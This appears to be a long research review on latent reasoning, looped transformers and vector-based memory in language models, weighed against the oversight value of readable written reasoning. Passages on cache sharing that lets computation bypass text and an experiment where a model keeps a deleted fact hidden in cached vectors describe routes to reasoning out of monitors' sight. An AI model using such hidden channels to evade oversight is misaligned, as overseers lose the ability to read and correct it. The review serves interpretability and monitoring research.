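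This is the best result so far for latent reasoning compared with reasoning in words. The latent model scored four points higher on average with less than a third of the tokens, and each latent step takes about as much compute as a written one. Before reinforcement learning, it had been three points behind.

But the written model wasn't strong. With 64 tries per problem, it solved only 7 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while the latent model solved 14 or 15. In a parallel experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, the written model's training broke down partway through. The researchers avoided existing reasoning models because those were trained on data that nobody outside the companies has, and a latent version trained on less would have been at a disadvantage. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves open whether latent reasoning could beat a written reasoner trained as thoroughly as possible. The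 AIME 2024 lead is also only about three problems.

Results in this area depend heavily on the setup. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) introduced an earlier way of training models to reason in blended words, and its subtitle says that the method surpasses reinforcement learning on ordinary tokens. But when *Latent-GRPO* applied the method to its own 7B model, the model's average score fell from 27.0% to 24.4%. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports beating both written reasoning and earlier latent methods, but the 9.5% margin it highlights is over the latent methods.

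### Training one word at a time

All of these models started as ordinary language models and learned to think in vectors later. Teaching a model to do this from the start of training is much harder, because feeding vectors back into the model stops it from processing all the tokens of a text in parallel.

If each word in "Mary put the kettle on" is one token, an ordinary model trains on all five words in a single pass. With feedback, the model needs the vector from each word before it can process the next, so the sentence takes five passes in a row. Wang and colleagues train on stretches of 8,192 tokens, and each stretch would take 8,192 passes in a row.

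Coconut has the same problem on a smaller scale. With six continuous thoughts, each training example needs seven passes, and the training signal has to travel back through all of them. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* gives this computation as the reason Hao and colleagues stopped at six. In the 7B comparison, the model that reasoned in text used more than 5,000 tokens per problem.

Researchers have tried several ways around this. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes taking the vectors from a written solution. Because the vectors are known in advance, the positions can train in parallel, but only on problems that come with worked solutions. In other work, including *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), the model drafts all its thought vectors together and refines them as a group.

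For ordinary text, the most popular solution is to guess the vectors and then correct the guesses. In a first pass, the model reads "Mary put the kettle on" without any feedback and saves the top-layer vector at each word. In a second pass, every word receives the vector saved at the word before it. "Put" now has the right input, but "the" has a slightly outdated one, because "put" had no feedback when the model computed its vector. A third pass corrects "the", and five passes would make every vector exact. Each pass handles all the words at once, and the vectors usually stop changing much after two or three passes, so a long text needs about three passes instead of thousands.

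The number of passes needed isn't settled. Wang and colleagues found that three were enough, and used more than one in only a quarter of their training batches. *The Temporal Residual* (2026), which adds feedback to models that have already been trained, uses six. It reports that models trained with fewer than six get worse as they approach the exact calculation, which they use when generating text.

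Feeding vectors back into the model can also slow reinforcement learning, even though the model already writes its attempts one token at a time. After the model has changed, developers often need to recompute how likely it is to produce an earlier attempt. This takes one parallel pass if the model reasons only in text, but an exact calculation takes one pass per token if vectors are fed back. Wang and colleagues found that three parallel passes give a close approximation, but they haven't yet tried this in reinforcement learning.

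### What feedback adds at equal cost

These feedback models, which resemble Agent-3 in adding vectors to written text, allow a cleaner comparison of costs than Coconut does.

Wang and colleagues trained a feedback model with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, it scored within a point of an ordinary model on two mathematics tests and two programming tests, though the ordinary model was trained on 400 billion tokens. The feedback model didn't halve the computation, because it needed extra passes. Multiplying tokens by passes and including the later training gives about 310 billion for the feedback model and 418 billion for the ordinary one, or roughly a quarter less computation.

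In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every layer read what the deeper layers computed for the previous word. They found that the top layer isn't the best source of feedback, possibly because its vector is specialised for choosing the next word, which the model receives anyway. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, improved its average over seventeen tests from 45.1% to 47.0%. A smaller one matched an ordinary model trained on 1.38 times as many tokens. However, they used two passes during the last quarter of training, which raised the compute to around 1.25 times as much and offsets most of the gain.

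Both comparisons hold model size fixed, but a company could instead spend the extra computation on a larger ordinary model. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) examines that alternative by fitting a formula to results from models of 60 to 778 million parameters, trained with and without feedback. At a fixed size, models with feedback reach the same prediction error with 44–48% less computation when they train on 400 different tokens per parameter and go through them twice. With only 12.5 tokens per parameter, they need 8% more computation.

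According to the formula, feedback makes a model predict text as well as an ordinary one with 10–19% more parameters, but it raises the cost of training by 20–27%. If that extra money is spent on a larger ordinary model instead, the larger model predicts text slightly better in every fitted case. But it costs about 20% more to run for each token it writes, and it needs more memory.

This may be the most useful number in the literature on feedback for estimating the capability penalty. It suggests that a company that gives up this kind of feedback could recover the lost performance by building a somewhat larger model, mainly at the price of higher running costs. That penalty would be much smaller than a drop from 70 to 20. However, the models were small, and Huang and colleagues measured how well they predict text and how they did on some simple tests. Feedback could help a model that thinks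 for hours in ways that don't show up in predicting the next word.

Feedback might also make reasoning shorter. Before instruction training, Wang and colleagues' model often reached its answers in fewer tokens, but the effect shrank after the model learned from ordinary written solutions. They suspect these examples taught it to write out every step again.

### Do the vectors do the work?

A model that produces continuous thoughts can score well without using what is in them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by inserting the marker that ends latent mode after zero to five of the six vectors and checking whether the answer changed. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the answer almost never changed, even when the model had no vectors at all. Models with written reasoning needed 47–98% of it before their answers settled.

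Coconut probably did so much better than a model that answers immediately because of how it was trained. Coconut learns from written solutions early in its training, while the immediate-answer model is not trained on them at all. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could each answer in three ways: immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's vectors then gave no advantage over answering immediately, and CODI's scores with the two methods were within 0.4 points of each other. The models may still search for a path while they read the question, but they don't need the continuous thoughts to do it.

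The models did need their vectors for arithmetic, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them. They compared each vector with the model's vocabulary and listed the ten closest words. For Carmen's puzzles, the top-ranked words included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the intermediate results in the right order. Across the test set, they found a complete correct solution in 65–93% of the problems that the models got right, depending on the model. They found solutions to unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time.

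These percentages assume that any number in the question is available for the calculation. Without that assumption, they drop to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, which mostly store results rather than the numbers used to calculate them.

A number that appears in a vector might also play no part in the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), another study of Coconut and CODI, warns of this in its title. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked for it by changing a number in the question and seeing whether the decoded result changed as it should. For Coconut on GPT-2, this confirmed a full solution for 67% of correct answers when all three changes had to work, and for 93% when one was enough. The results for Coconut on Llama were much lower, by up to 49 points.

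In these small models, the vectors seem to be a kind of shorthand for the written solution. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor them, but it gives little support to the idea that vectors allow a better way of thinking.

*The Weight of Silence*, the chess study, went further and replaced the vectors. Its model, Qwen3-14B, is the largest here at 14 billion parameters, though training adjusted only a small add-on to it. The model produces four continuous thoughts before each move. After reinforcement learning, it made legal moves in 58% of 100 test positions. The figure was still 58% with the same average vector in all four places, 60% with random vectors of the same length, and 57% with no vectors at all. It fell sharply, to 9%, only with vectors of zeros, which the model had never encountered. The results before reinforcement learning followed the same pattern.

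In its main test, the latent model made more legal moves than a version trained to reason in words, 61% against 52%. Random vectors work just as well as the model's continuous thoughts, so that lead must come from changes to the model's weights during training rather than from anything it works out in those thoughts.

This experiment is less informative about what vectors could do in a better model. The chess model found the best move only 9–10% of the time, about as often as random legal moves would by the study's estimate, so there may have been no useful thinking to disrupt. Reinforcement learning also adjusted only the words that came after the vectors and never rewarded the vectors directly. When the training schedule went from four vectors to six, the share of legal moves fell from 48% to 19%, which suggests the model had not learned to use the vectors.

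Other studies have found evidence that some models use their vectors to reach answers. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning has a latent step that carries out problem-specific computation important for the answer. Nearly all of that computation happens in a single transition, as the model enters latent mode. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that simple edits to the vectors consistently improved results in models of up to 8 billion parameters, which suggests that the models use the vectors.

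Wang and colleagues' model can also run with its feedback switched off, which allows a similar check. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the version trained on 200 billion tokens scored 45.1% with feedback and 42.5% without it, while an ordinary model trained on the same text scored 37.2%. About two thirds of the improvement remained without the vectors. On GSM8K only about a third did, so most of the improvement there came from the feedback itself.

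Such a model might not be as easy to read as Coconut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble those solutions. A model that learns to use vectors during pretraining, as the feedback models do, is under less pressure to keep them close to words.

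## How much do looped transformers gain?

Models that feed vectors from one token to the next are hard to train because they have to process a text one token at a time. Looped transformers avoid this problem. They send each token's vector through the same layers several times before choosing the next token, which adds computation without adding parameters. The idea dates from 2018. According to Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, it drew much more attention in 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it.

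### The same layers, several times

Many looped models have three parts. A few opening layers process the input, a middle block runs several times, and a few closing layers use the result to predict the next token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model of this kind called Huginn, which has two opening layers, a middle block of four, and two closing layers. After 32 loops, a token has gone through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

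If e is the output of the opening layers and s_i is the model's state after loop i, then each loop computes

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}),

where R is the repeated block. The block receives e on every loop, so the original input stays available however much the state changes. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, a method that approaches a solution through many small corrections. It has to use the data each time to work out the next correction.

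Other models loop the whole stack. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a model trained at ByteDance and several universities. Its smaller version has 24 layers and runs them four times, so each token goes through 24 × 4 = 96 layers. This takes about as much computation as 96 separate layers of the same width, but the layers need only a quarter of the parameters. Looping doesn't save memory on the KV cache, because a layer produces different keys and values on each pass and the model normally stores them all.

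Its hidden serial depth is also about that of an ordinary 96-layer model. By contrast, a model that uses continuous thoughts, such as Coconut, can take many vector steps in a row before it writes anything, and each step takes up space in its context, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out. A looped model takes all its extra steps within one token and normally discards the final state once it has chosen the next token. The next token starts again at loop 1. Each loop can read earlier tokens through the KV cache, but only what the same loop stored for them, so long reasoning still has to pass through text.

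Training also stays parallel, because all the tokens in a text can go through loop 1 together, then loop 2, and so on. With four loops, a text takes four parallel passes, whatever its length.

### With equal parameters

Looped transformers do well compared with ordinary models that have the same number of parameters, but those models use much less computation. When the amount of computation is equal, the ordinary model can have several times as many parameters, and looping does much less well.

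Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on about 800 billion tokens. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging 32, so that the model could later run with different numbers of loops. They also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the block only once, and compared the two after 180 billion tokens.

| Test | Twin without loops, 180B tokens | Huginn with 32 loops, 180B tokens | Huginn with 32 loops, 800B tokens |
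|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.8% | 9.0% | 34.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 27.0% | 29.2% | 38.2% |
| SciQ (science facts) | 73.2% | 80.6% | 93.5% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 37.3% | 48.8% | 65.2% |

Geiping and colleagues conclude that looping helps more on harder tests such as ARC-Challenge than on tests of simple recall such as SciQ. Their figures don't really support this, since looping added 7.4 points on SciQ and 2.2 on ARC-Challenge. The fivefold improvement in mathematics is better evidence, although the resulting score of 9% is still low.

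The benefit of further loops depends on the task and on how much material the prompt contains. The finished model, tested with up to 64 loops, solves no GSM8K problems with one loop. Its mathematics and programming scores keep rising well after its HellaSwag score levels off at about eight loops. On ARC-Challenge, it stops improving after 8 to 12 loops if it sees only the question, but after about 32 if the prompt also contains 25 to 50 worked examples.

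Huginn's scores look less impressive given how much computation it used. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took about as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, yet it roughly matched OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on general tests. It was much better at mathematics, but its training data contained an unusually large share of mathematics and code. Huginn was a first attempt, trained in a single large run on a largely untested mix of data.

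Ouro is stronger evidence that looping helps. Its two versions have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and both were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller one scored 78.9% on GSM8K, against 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with almost three times as many parameters. On MATH-500, it scored 82.4% against 59.6%. It scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 67.4% against 73.2%.

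This pattern makes sense if looping helps a model use facts but doesn't help it store them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in controlled experiments that models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops, but that looped models are much better at tasks that require combining several facts.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) compares models that run a block of four layers one to 12 times with ordinary models of the same depth. In both, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth. On simple reasoning tasks, doubling the depth by looping added 1.19 times as much accuracy as doubling it with new layers. This is a ratio of slopes, so it doesn't mean that the looped models scored 19% higher. But it suggests that some reasoning depends more on the number of steps than on having different parameters for each step.

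### With equal compute

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main objection to looping, which is that a company with N times as much training compute usually gets a better model by using N times as many parameters than by looping N times. The paper argues that the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, with its four loops, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. For Huginn it suggests 112 billion (3.5 billion times 32). That seems too high, because only about 1.5 billion of Huginn's parameters are in the repeated block and training computes corrections through only the last eight loops.

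Google's Gemma 3 12B is close to the size suggested for an equal-compute comparison with Ouro. Ouro scores higher on MATH-500 (90.9% against 83.2%) and lower on HellaSwag (79.7% against 83.7%). These results may mean that looping holds up well at equal compute, but they may also reflect training data, since Google trained Gemma on different data and Ouro's later training included a lot of mathematics and many worked solutions.

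Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, removed this problem by training 116 small models on the same text. In every model, each token went through 20 layer steps. The first two and last two layers ran once each. Depending on the model, the 16 steps in between came from 16 separate layers, eight layers run twice, four run four times, or two run eight times. At a given width, the models used nearly the same compute per token, but the most heavily looped ones had less than a third as many parameters as those without loops.

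The researchers then estimated how many parameters an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well:

effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec.

Here N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_rec is the number inside it, and r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, a block run four times would be as good as four separate blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra loops would be useless. The measured value is 0.46, so running a block four times is about as good as having 4^0.46 = 1.9 separate blocks but takes as much compute as four.

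For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. So it predicts text better than an ordinary model of its own size but worse than one trained with the same compute. This disadvantage was about as large in a further test with about 20 times as much compute.

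This doesn't settle how looping affects reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems, possibly because their models were too small. According to the summary in *SMELT* (2026), Saunshi and colleagues earlier found that looped models predicted text worse than ordinary ones with equal compute but did disproportionately well on reasoning.

Schwethelm and colleagues also report cutting training compute per token by about 30% by running all the model's loops but computing corrections only for the later half. The model can then train on more text with the same compute, which improves its predictions, but each loop becomes less useful, and φ falls to 0.38. The saving is relative to a looped model trained in full, so it doesn't show that looping is faster than using separate layers.

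The value of a loop can also rise. When the researchers let the model carry two parallel streams of vectors between loops, φ rose to 0.65, and models with two loops matched or beat ordinary ones at some budgets. They didn't give the ordinary models the same improvement, but they expect it would have made only a modest difference.

### Loopie's answer

Gao and colleagues say that their model, Loopie, overcomes the objection. Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so about two billion of its 20 billion parameters are active at a time. It runs each layer twice before moving on to the next.

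Loopie at first performed worse than an ordinary model based on the Qwen3 design, with 30 billion parameters, three billion of them active. It began to do better after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Smaller versions of Loopie also beat their ordinary counterparts at all four sizes tested.

But by "the same compute budget", Gao and colleagues mean the same time per training step. Loopie runs 27 layers twice, with vectors of 2,304 numbers, while the ordinary model runs 48 layers once, with vectors of 2,048. The main computation in a layer grows with the square of the vector's length, so the ratio is

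(27 × 2 × 2304²) / (48 × 2048²) = 1.42.

Loopie thus does about 42% more of this computation in the same time. This is because it has fewer separate layers and so keeps fewer intermediate results in memory during training. The researchers used the free memory to process twice as much text at once on each chip, which made the chips more efficient. The speedup helps a company that pays for chips by the hour, but it depends on the hardware and software. It doesn't show that a given amount of computation achieves more in a loop than in separate layers.

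In another experiment, they compared models with N loops to models with N times as many layers. The models with more layers still had an advantage, although the model with twice the layers used substantially more compute than the two-loop model. The second loop was the most worthwhile, and returns diminished quickly after it, which is why Loopie stops at two. They claim that a small amount of looping can be worthwhile, not that a company should loop as often as possible.

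The finished model scored 92.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 90.1% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B. Gao and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens of pretraining, while Loopie needed only 3.5 trillion. That figure excludes another two trillion tokens of instructions and worked answers, at least 20 times as much as models usually get at that stage. The score shows that a looped model can reason well, but it isn't clear how much the loops contributed.

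### A stricter test

*SMELT*, from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, gives a cleaner comparison. Its looped and ordinary models have nearly the same computation per token, total number of parameters and KV cache size, which is possible because they are mixture-of-experts models. In one example, the researchers run the middle six of 12 layers twice. To offset the extra computation, they shorten the vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. This would leave the model with fewer parameters, so they increase the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. The extra experts add almost no computation because each token still uses only eight of them.

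The looped models predicted text better at every size tested, up to 54 billion parameters. To match an ordinary model's quality, they needed 7–10% less training compute at the smaller of two budgets and 15–18% less at the larger, which was ten times the size. Schwethelm and colleagues tested dense models, which had to give up parameters in order to loop, and this probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

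If the saving were the same for frontier models, a company that gave up this kind of looping would need about 7–22% more training compute to make up for it. That is very small next to a fall from 70 to 20. The company also might not need to give up looping to keep its models' reasoning readable, because running the middle half of the layers twice makes the model only 1.5 times as deep.

The benefit could be larger, since it grew with the budget, was greatest on code, and was greater on benchmarks than the improvement in text prediction would suggest. The researchers estimate a saving of 20–24% for a budget ten times larger again, which is still far less compute than frontier models use. But that estimate is very uncertain, and for two of the three types of model they tested, the range includes no saving.

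### Why not loop more often?

*SMELT* found that two loops worked better than three or four for the same amount of computation. Adding loops without adding computation requires shorter vectors, and at some point the model loses more from being narrow than it gains from being deep. Raschka describes a similar choice in Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

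Instability has been a problem for looped models from the start. Zhu, Wang and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops but cut the number to four after sudden jumps in its error. Geiping and colleagues had two failed runs before Huginn worked. In the first, the model produced the same internal state for every token. In the second, it learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops worked no better than one.

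Part of the problem is that a repeated block tends to make similar changes to a vector each time. If 32 separate layers each add a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the total is about 5.7 (√32) times as long as one of them, but if one block adds the same vector 32 times, the total is 32 times as long. *SMELT* therefore divides the looped layers' changes by the number of loops. *DeepLoop* (2026) and *Loop-μP* (2026) work out other rules for scaling them. In tests on small models, *DeepLoop*'s rule made almost no difference with one loop but reduced the error with more.

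Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, found another cause in the way the loop combines its previous state with the input. They write the update as

h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + (what the layers add),

where h_t is the state after loop t, e is the input from the opening layers, and A and B are learned. If A makes the state 20% longer each time, and nothing else counteracts this, the state becomes 4.3 times as long after eight loops and 342 times as long after 32. The training runs that failed had learned values of A that could make the state grow, while successful runs had learned values that made it shrink. Their model, Parcae, only allows values that make it shrink. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while an earlier looped design managed only the lowest.

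Parcae uses eight loops during training. With 770 million parameters, it scored 25.1 on a collection of language tests, nearly matching the 25.4 scored by an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. This comparison again favours looping, because the looped model uses more computation for its size.

Prairie and colleagues also asked whether extra compute should go to more loops or more training text when the number of parameters is fixed, for example because the model must fit on a small device. For a model with 140 million parameters, the best number of loops rose from two to ten as the compute budget grew 64-fold. So more loops can be worthwhile for a company that is short of memory, even if one that has room for a larger model should use fewer.

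But a looped model can't keep improving its answers just by running more loops than it was trained with. Even with stable training, Parcae's improvement levelled off near the number of loops used in training. A written chain of thought can continue for thousands of tokens, and the model runs a fresh set of loops for each one.

Variable loop counts also complicate reinforcement learning. Ouro can stop looping early on easy tokens, but the standard software for fast text generation requires every token to follow the same path. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried two ways around this, including always using four loops, and neither improved on the model they already had. They suggest that such small models may have had little left to gain. Loopie, which always uses two loops, went through large-scale reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming.

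*Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) tests a recipe for looping mixture-of-experts models more than twice, on models with about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

### What happens inside the loops?

If each loop were a step in a hidden chain of thought, a researcher might find "10 × 3 = 30" after one loop and "30 + 40 = 70" after another, much as Dilgren and Wiegreffe found intermediate results in Coconut's vectors. Gao and colleagues, summarizing such studies, report that the evidence for this in looped models is mixed and depends on the depth. Looped models often settle toward a stable state or repeat the processing stages that an ordinary model goes through once.

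Geiping and colleagues tracked how Huginn's state for each token changed from loop to loop. For many tokens, the state soon stopped changing. For others, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, it cycled through a repeating pattern. Sometimes it moved steadily in one direction, which might be a way of counting loops. The state usually took longer to settle for tokens in important parts of a question. These patterns show where the model does more work, but they don't translate into sentences that a monitor could read.

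Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, so an observer can see whether its answer changes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues argue that these intermediate predictions match the final output better than a written chain of thought does, and that this makes them a more faithful account of the model's reasoning. The claim about faithfulness seems too strong, because if a model predicts "yes" after both the second and fourth loops, an observer knows when it reached its answer but not why it chose that answer.

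Models with only two loops may do little hidden reasoning. In the *SMELT* models, the second pass uses many of the same experts as the first and attends to many of the same tokens, though it pays more attention to relevant words and less to the start of the text, where transformers often put spare attention. Its changes to the vectors are larger but point in a similar direction. The second pass therefore seems to strengthen what the first did more than it adds a new step of reasoning.

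### When late loops feed the next token

Using few loops limits hidden serial depth only if each loop reads earlier tokens' results from the same loop. Some memory-saving methods don't meet this condition.

A model with 32 loops normally keeps 32 sets of keys and values for its repeated block. Geiping and colleagues showed that Huginn can also work with fewer sets by overwriting old ones. If it has room for four, loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 9 overwrites that, and so on until loop 29. When the model processes the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 29 stored for the previous token instead of what loop 1 stored.

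That token can therefore start from late results and build on them for another 28 loops before it stores its own results in the same place for the next token to use. Since the block has four layers, every token can add 28 × 4 = 112 layers to a continuous chain of computation. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain could reach about 112,000 layers, compared with 132 if the model kept its loops separate. The model still writes a token each time, but the words could be filler because the chain doesn't have to pass through them.

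Stopping early can create a similar path. If an easy token stops after ten loops, it has no results from loop 11 for later tokens to read. Huginn lets them read the deepest results available for each earlier token instead, so an early loop of a later token may read results from a late loop of an earlier one. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state, which passes a vector directly from one token to the next, much as Coconut does. This reduced the number of loops needed by one or two on average.

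None of this shows that Huginn reasons across tokens in this way. The researchers added these features after training, so the model never learned to use the longer path. It scored 5.86 on a conversation test with a cache of four sets and 5.63 with the full cache, which suggests only that sharing did no harm. Nanbeige's developers got worse results when they shared the cache between passes, and released the version with separate caches.

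Training a model to use such a path would also bring back the problem that looping avoids, because loop 1 of each token would need the results of loop 29 from the previous token. As with other kinds of feedback, this would matter less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. An overseer therefore needs to know how a looped model's cache works, as well as how many loops it runs, to tell how far it can reason without passing through text.

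## Do memories and messages held as vectors beat written ones?

Besides reasoning in vectors, Safer-1 gives up vector memory and vector messages. Researchers have tested these two separately, mostly on open models with at most about 32 billion parameters. In their tests, vectors saved a lot of time and hardware, but it is less clear that they make agents more accurate than good written notes and messages do.

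### How agents take notes

An agent that works for hours fills up its context, the text the model can attend to at one time. Every file it opens and test log it reads stays there, and the KV cache grows as the context does. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes of memory for a context of 128,000 tokens.

The usual remedy is compaction. *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two operations. When the context reaches a set size, the agent deletes part of it, and it may write something shorter in its place, usually a summary. The agent then continues from the summary and any text it kept. Agents can also save notes to files and reopen them later. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) cites compaction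 guides from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a post on "self-summarization" from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Public features like these wouldn't reveal how a company's internal agents store their memories.

Most systems compact their context when space runs low, which may be in the middle of a difficult step. *AutoCompact* (2026) instead trains a coding agent to decide for itself when to compact. Just over half of its training examples teach the agent to write down the state it will continue from, and the rest teach it when to compact and how to resume.

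Writing good notes is hard. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their chain of thought into blocks and replace each one with a short written record called a memento. On average, a block of 1,150 tokens becomes a memento of 194. To make training examples, they had a GPT-5 model write mementos and used a second call to the model to grade them. Only 28% of the first drafts passed, and those that failed often left out a formula or an intermediate value. After feedback and rewriting, 92% passed.

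Qwen3-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2026 when mementos replaced its full reasoning, against 75.2% without compression, and its peak cache use was about half as large. Across five groups of tests, it lost an average of 3.5 points, and a model with eight billion parameters lost 6.3. Kontonis and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can close the remaining gap.

### What the cache adds to the words

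The model writes each memento while the full block is still in its context, so the memento's key and value vectors can hold information from the block that the words leave out. Kontonis and colleagues tested this by recomputing those vectors from the memento's words alone. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 15 points, even though the text was the same.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with worked examples. A model scored 63.4% when it saw examples before a question and 58.4% when it didn't. It still scored 62.3% when the researchers deleted the examples from the cache and kept only the question's vectors, so most of the benefit had already passed into those vectors.

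The 15-point difference is probably larger than the penalty for keeping memory in text, because the model had learned to rely on the extra information and then suddenly lost it, whereas OpenBrain would train Safer-1 with written memory from the start.

Penaloza and colleagues come closer to that situation. They used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. One version carried its old vectors forward after each compaction, and another reread the text it had kept. The first scored 52.7% and the second 53.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes, while a version that never compacted scored 51.5%. These differences are within the margin of error. The two compacting versions also used different rules for what to keep, but in text-based games, where the researchers tested each rule with and without carrying the vectors forward, doing so also made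 little difference to the final scores.

Carrying vectors forward instead of rereading text made training much faster. With the same rule for what to keep, the software agent reached its best performance in about 32 hours with vectors and about 60 with text. In one set of games, rereading took between 3.7 and 11.3 times as many chip-hours. So a company that insisted on text might end up with an equally good agent but pay twice as much to train it, or more if the agent compacts often and keeps a lot of text each time.

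Penaloza and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why an overseer might insist anyway. They told a model the name of a fruit, had it write a series of numbers, and then deleted the message that named the fruit. After reinforcement learning, the model could still name the fruit, and its accuracy rose to 100% when the series was long enough. The information was in the cached vectors for the numbers, though the numbers gave no hint of it. Someone who read only the agent's current context would not find out what it remembered, but a complete log, including deleted messages, would still contain the fruit's name.

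### Compressing documents into vectors

Some methods drop the words entirely. With gist tokens, a model learns to store a passage in the cached vectors of a few special tokens and then deletes the passage. Kontonis and colleagues point out that this gives up interpretability because the compressed passage exists only as vectors.

Eyuboglu and colleagues' Cartridges are small caches of vectors, each trained to stand in for one body of text, such as a patient's medical records. The model first reads sections of the text and writes and answers questions about them. The researchers then adjust the cache's vectors, but not the model's weights, until the model gives nearly the same answers with only the cache as it does with the section in its context. The questions matter because a model using a cache trained only to reproduce the text could recite it perfectly but was poor at answering other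 kinds of question.

On average across the tests, a Cartridge matched a model with the text in its context and used 38.6 times less memory. Summaries written by GPT-4o, one of the alternatives tested, lost quality even at half the original length. This is the best evidence that vectors can store more than text of the same size.

But a fixed summary is a weak form of written memory, because whoever writes it has to guess the questions in advance and the reader can't go back to the source. In another test, models had to translate from Kalamang, a language with few written materials, using a textbook of 484,000 tokens. A Cartridge trained on the whole book did much better than a model that read the first 130,000 tokens, but only matched a model that read a 60,000-token selection made by people. Each Cartridge takes about 30 minutes to train on eight Nvidia H100 chips, even for a model with only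 eight billion parameters. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections of documents.

O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues (2026), in *Still*, avoid a separate training run for each text by training one small network that can compress any cache in a single pass. In a reading test with 256,000 tokens of text, it shrank the cache 100-fold. The model then answered 40.7% of the questions correctly, against 55% with the full text and 22% with none, so the compressed cache kept a little over half the benefit of reading. The researchers, who work at Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, also found that written summaries kept some relevant content but did not stay accurate across the range of compression they tried.

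An agent must also compress its experience before it knows what it will need. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, tested such compression on agents that search for information. Their simplest method keeps the 20% of cached tokens that receive the most attention and deletes the rest. In the worst case, compressing each turn immediately cut a small Gemma model's score from 33% to 9%. Waiting one turn, to see what the agent paid attention to next, worked much better. Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.0% this way, against 52.5% with its full cache, and its peak cache shrank from 613,000 tokens to 175,000.

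The agent compensated for some of what it had lost by taking more turns, 31 on average instead of 18. In a smaller model, the share of searches that nearly repeated an earlier one rose from 11.7% to 21.3% under one of the compression methods. Total output still more than tripled because compression let the hardware serve more agents at once. Liu and colleagues compared vectors with other vectors, so their results don't show whether written notes would have done as well.

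### Memory that changes as it reads

The memory module in *Titans* (2025) is a small network inside the model whose weights keep changing while the model runs. Surprising text changes them more, and a forgetting mechanism fades out old material. *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning, describes three ways to attach the module. It can give the attention mechanism extra context, run alongside attention and adjust the result, or be a separate layer.

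The best 760-million-parameter versions of Titans averaged 52.5 on a set of language tests, against 48.6 for an ordinary transformer. Much of this lead may come from combining attention with any good recurrent memory, since an earlier hybrid scored 51.4. On BABILong, where a model must connect facts scattered through very long documents, a small Titans model beat Llama 3.1-8B, which could look up passages of text and had about 70 times as many parameters. The Titans model had trained for this test, which probably explains part of the result.

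*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the original Titans results hard to reproduce. Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had validated such architectures on large models, and that these architectures performed worse than attention on tasks that need precise recall.

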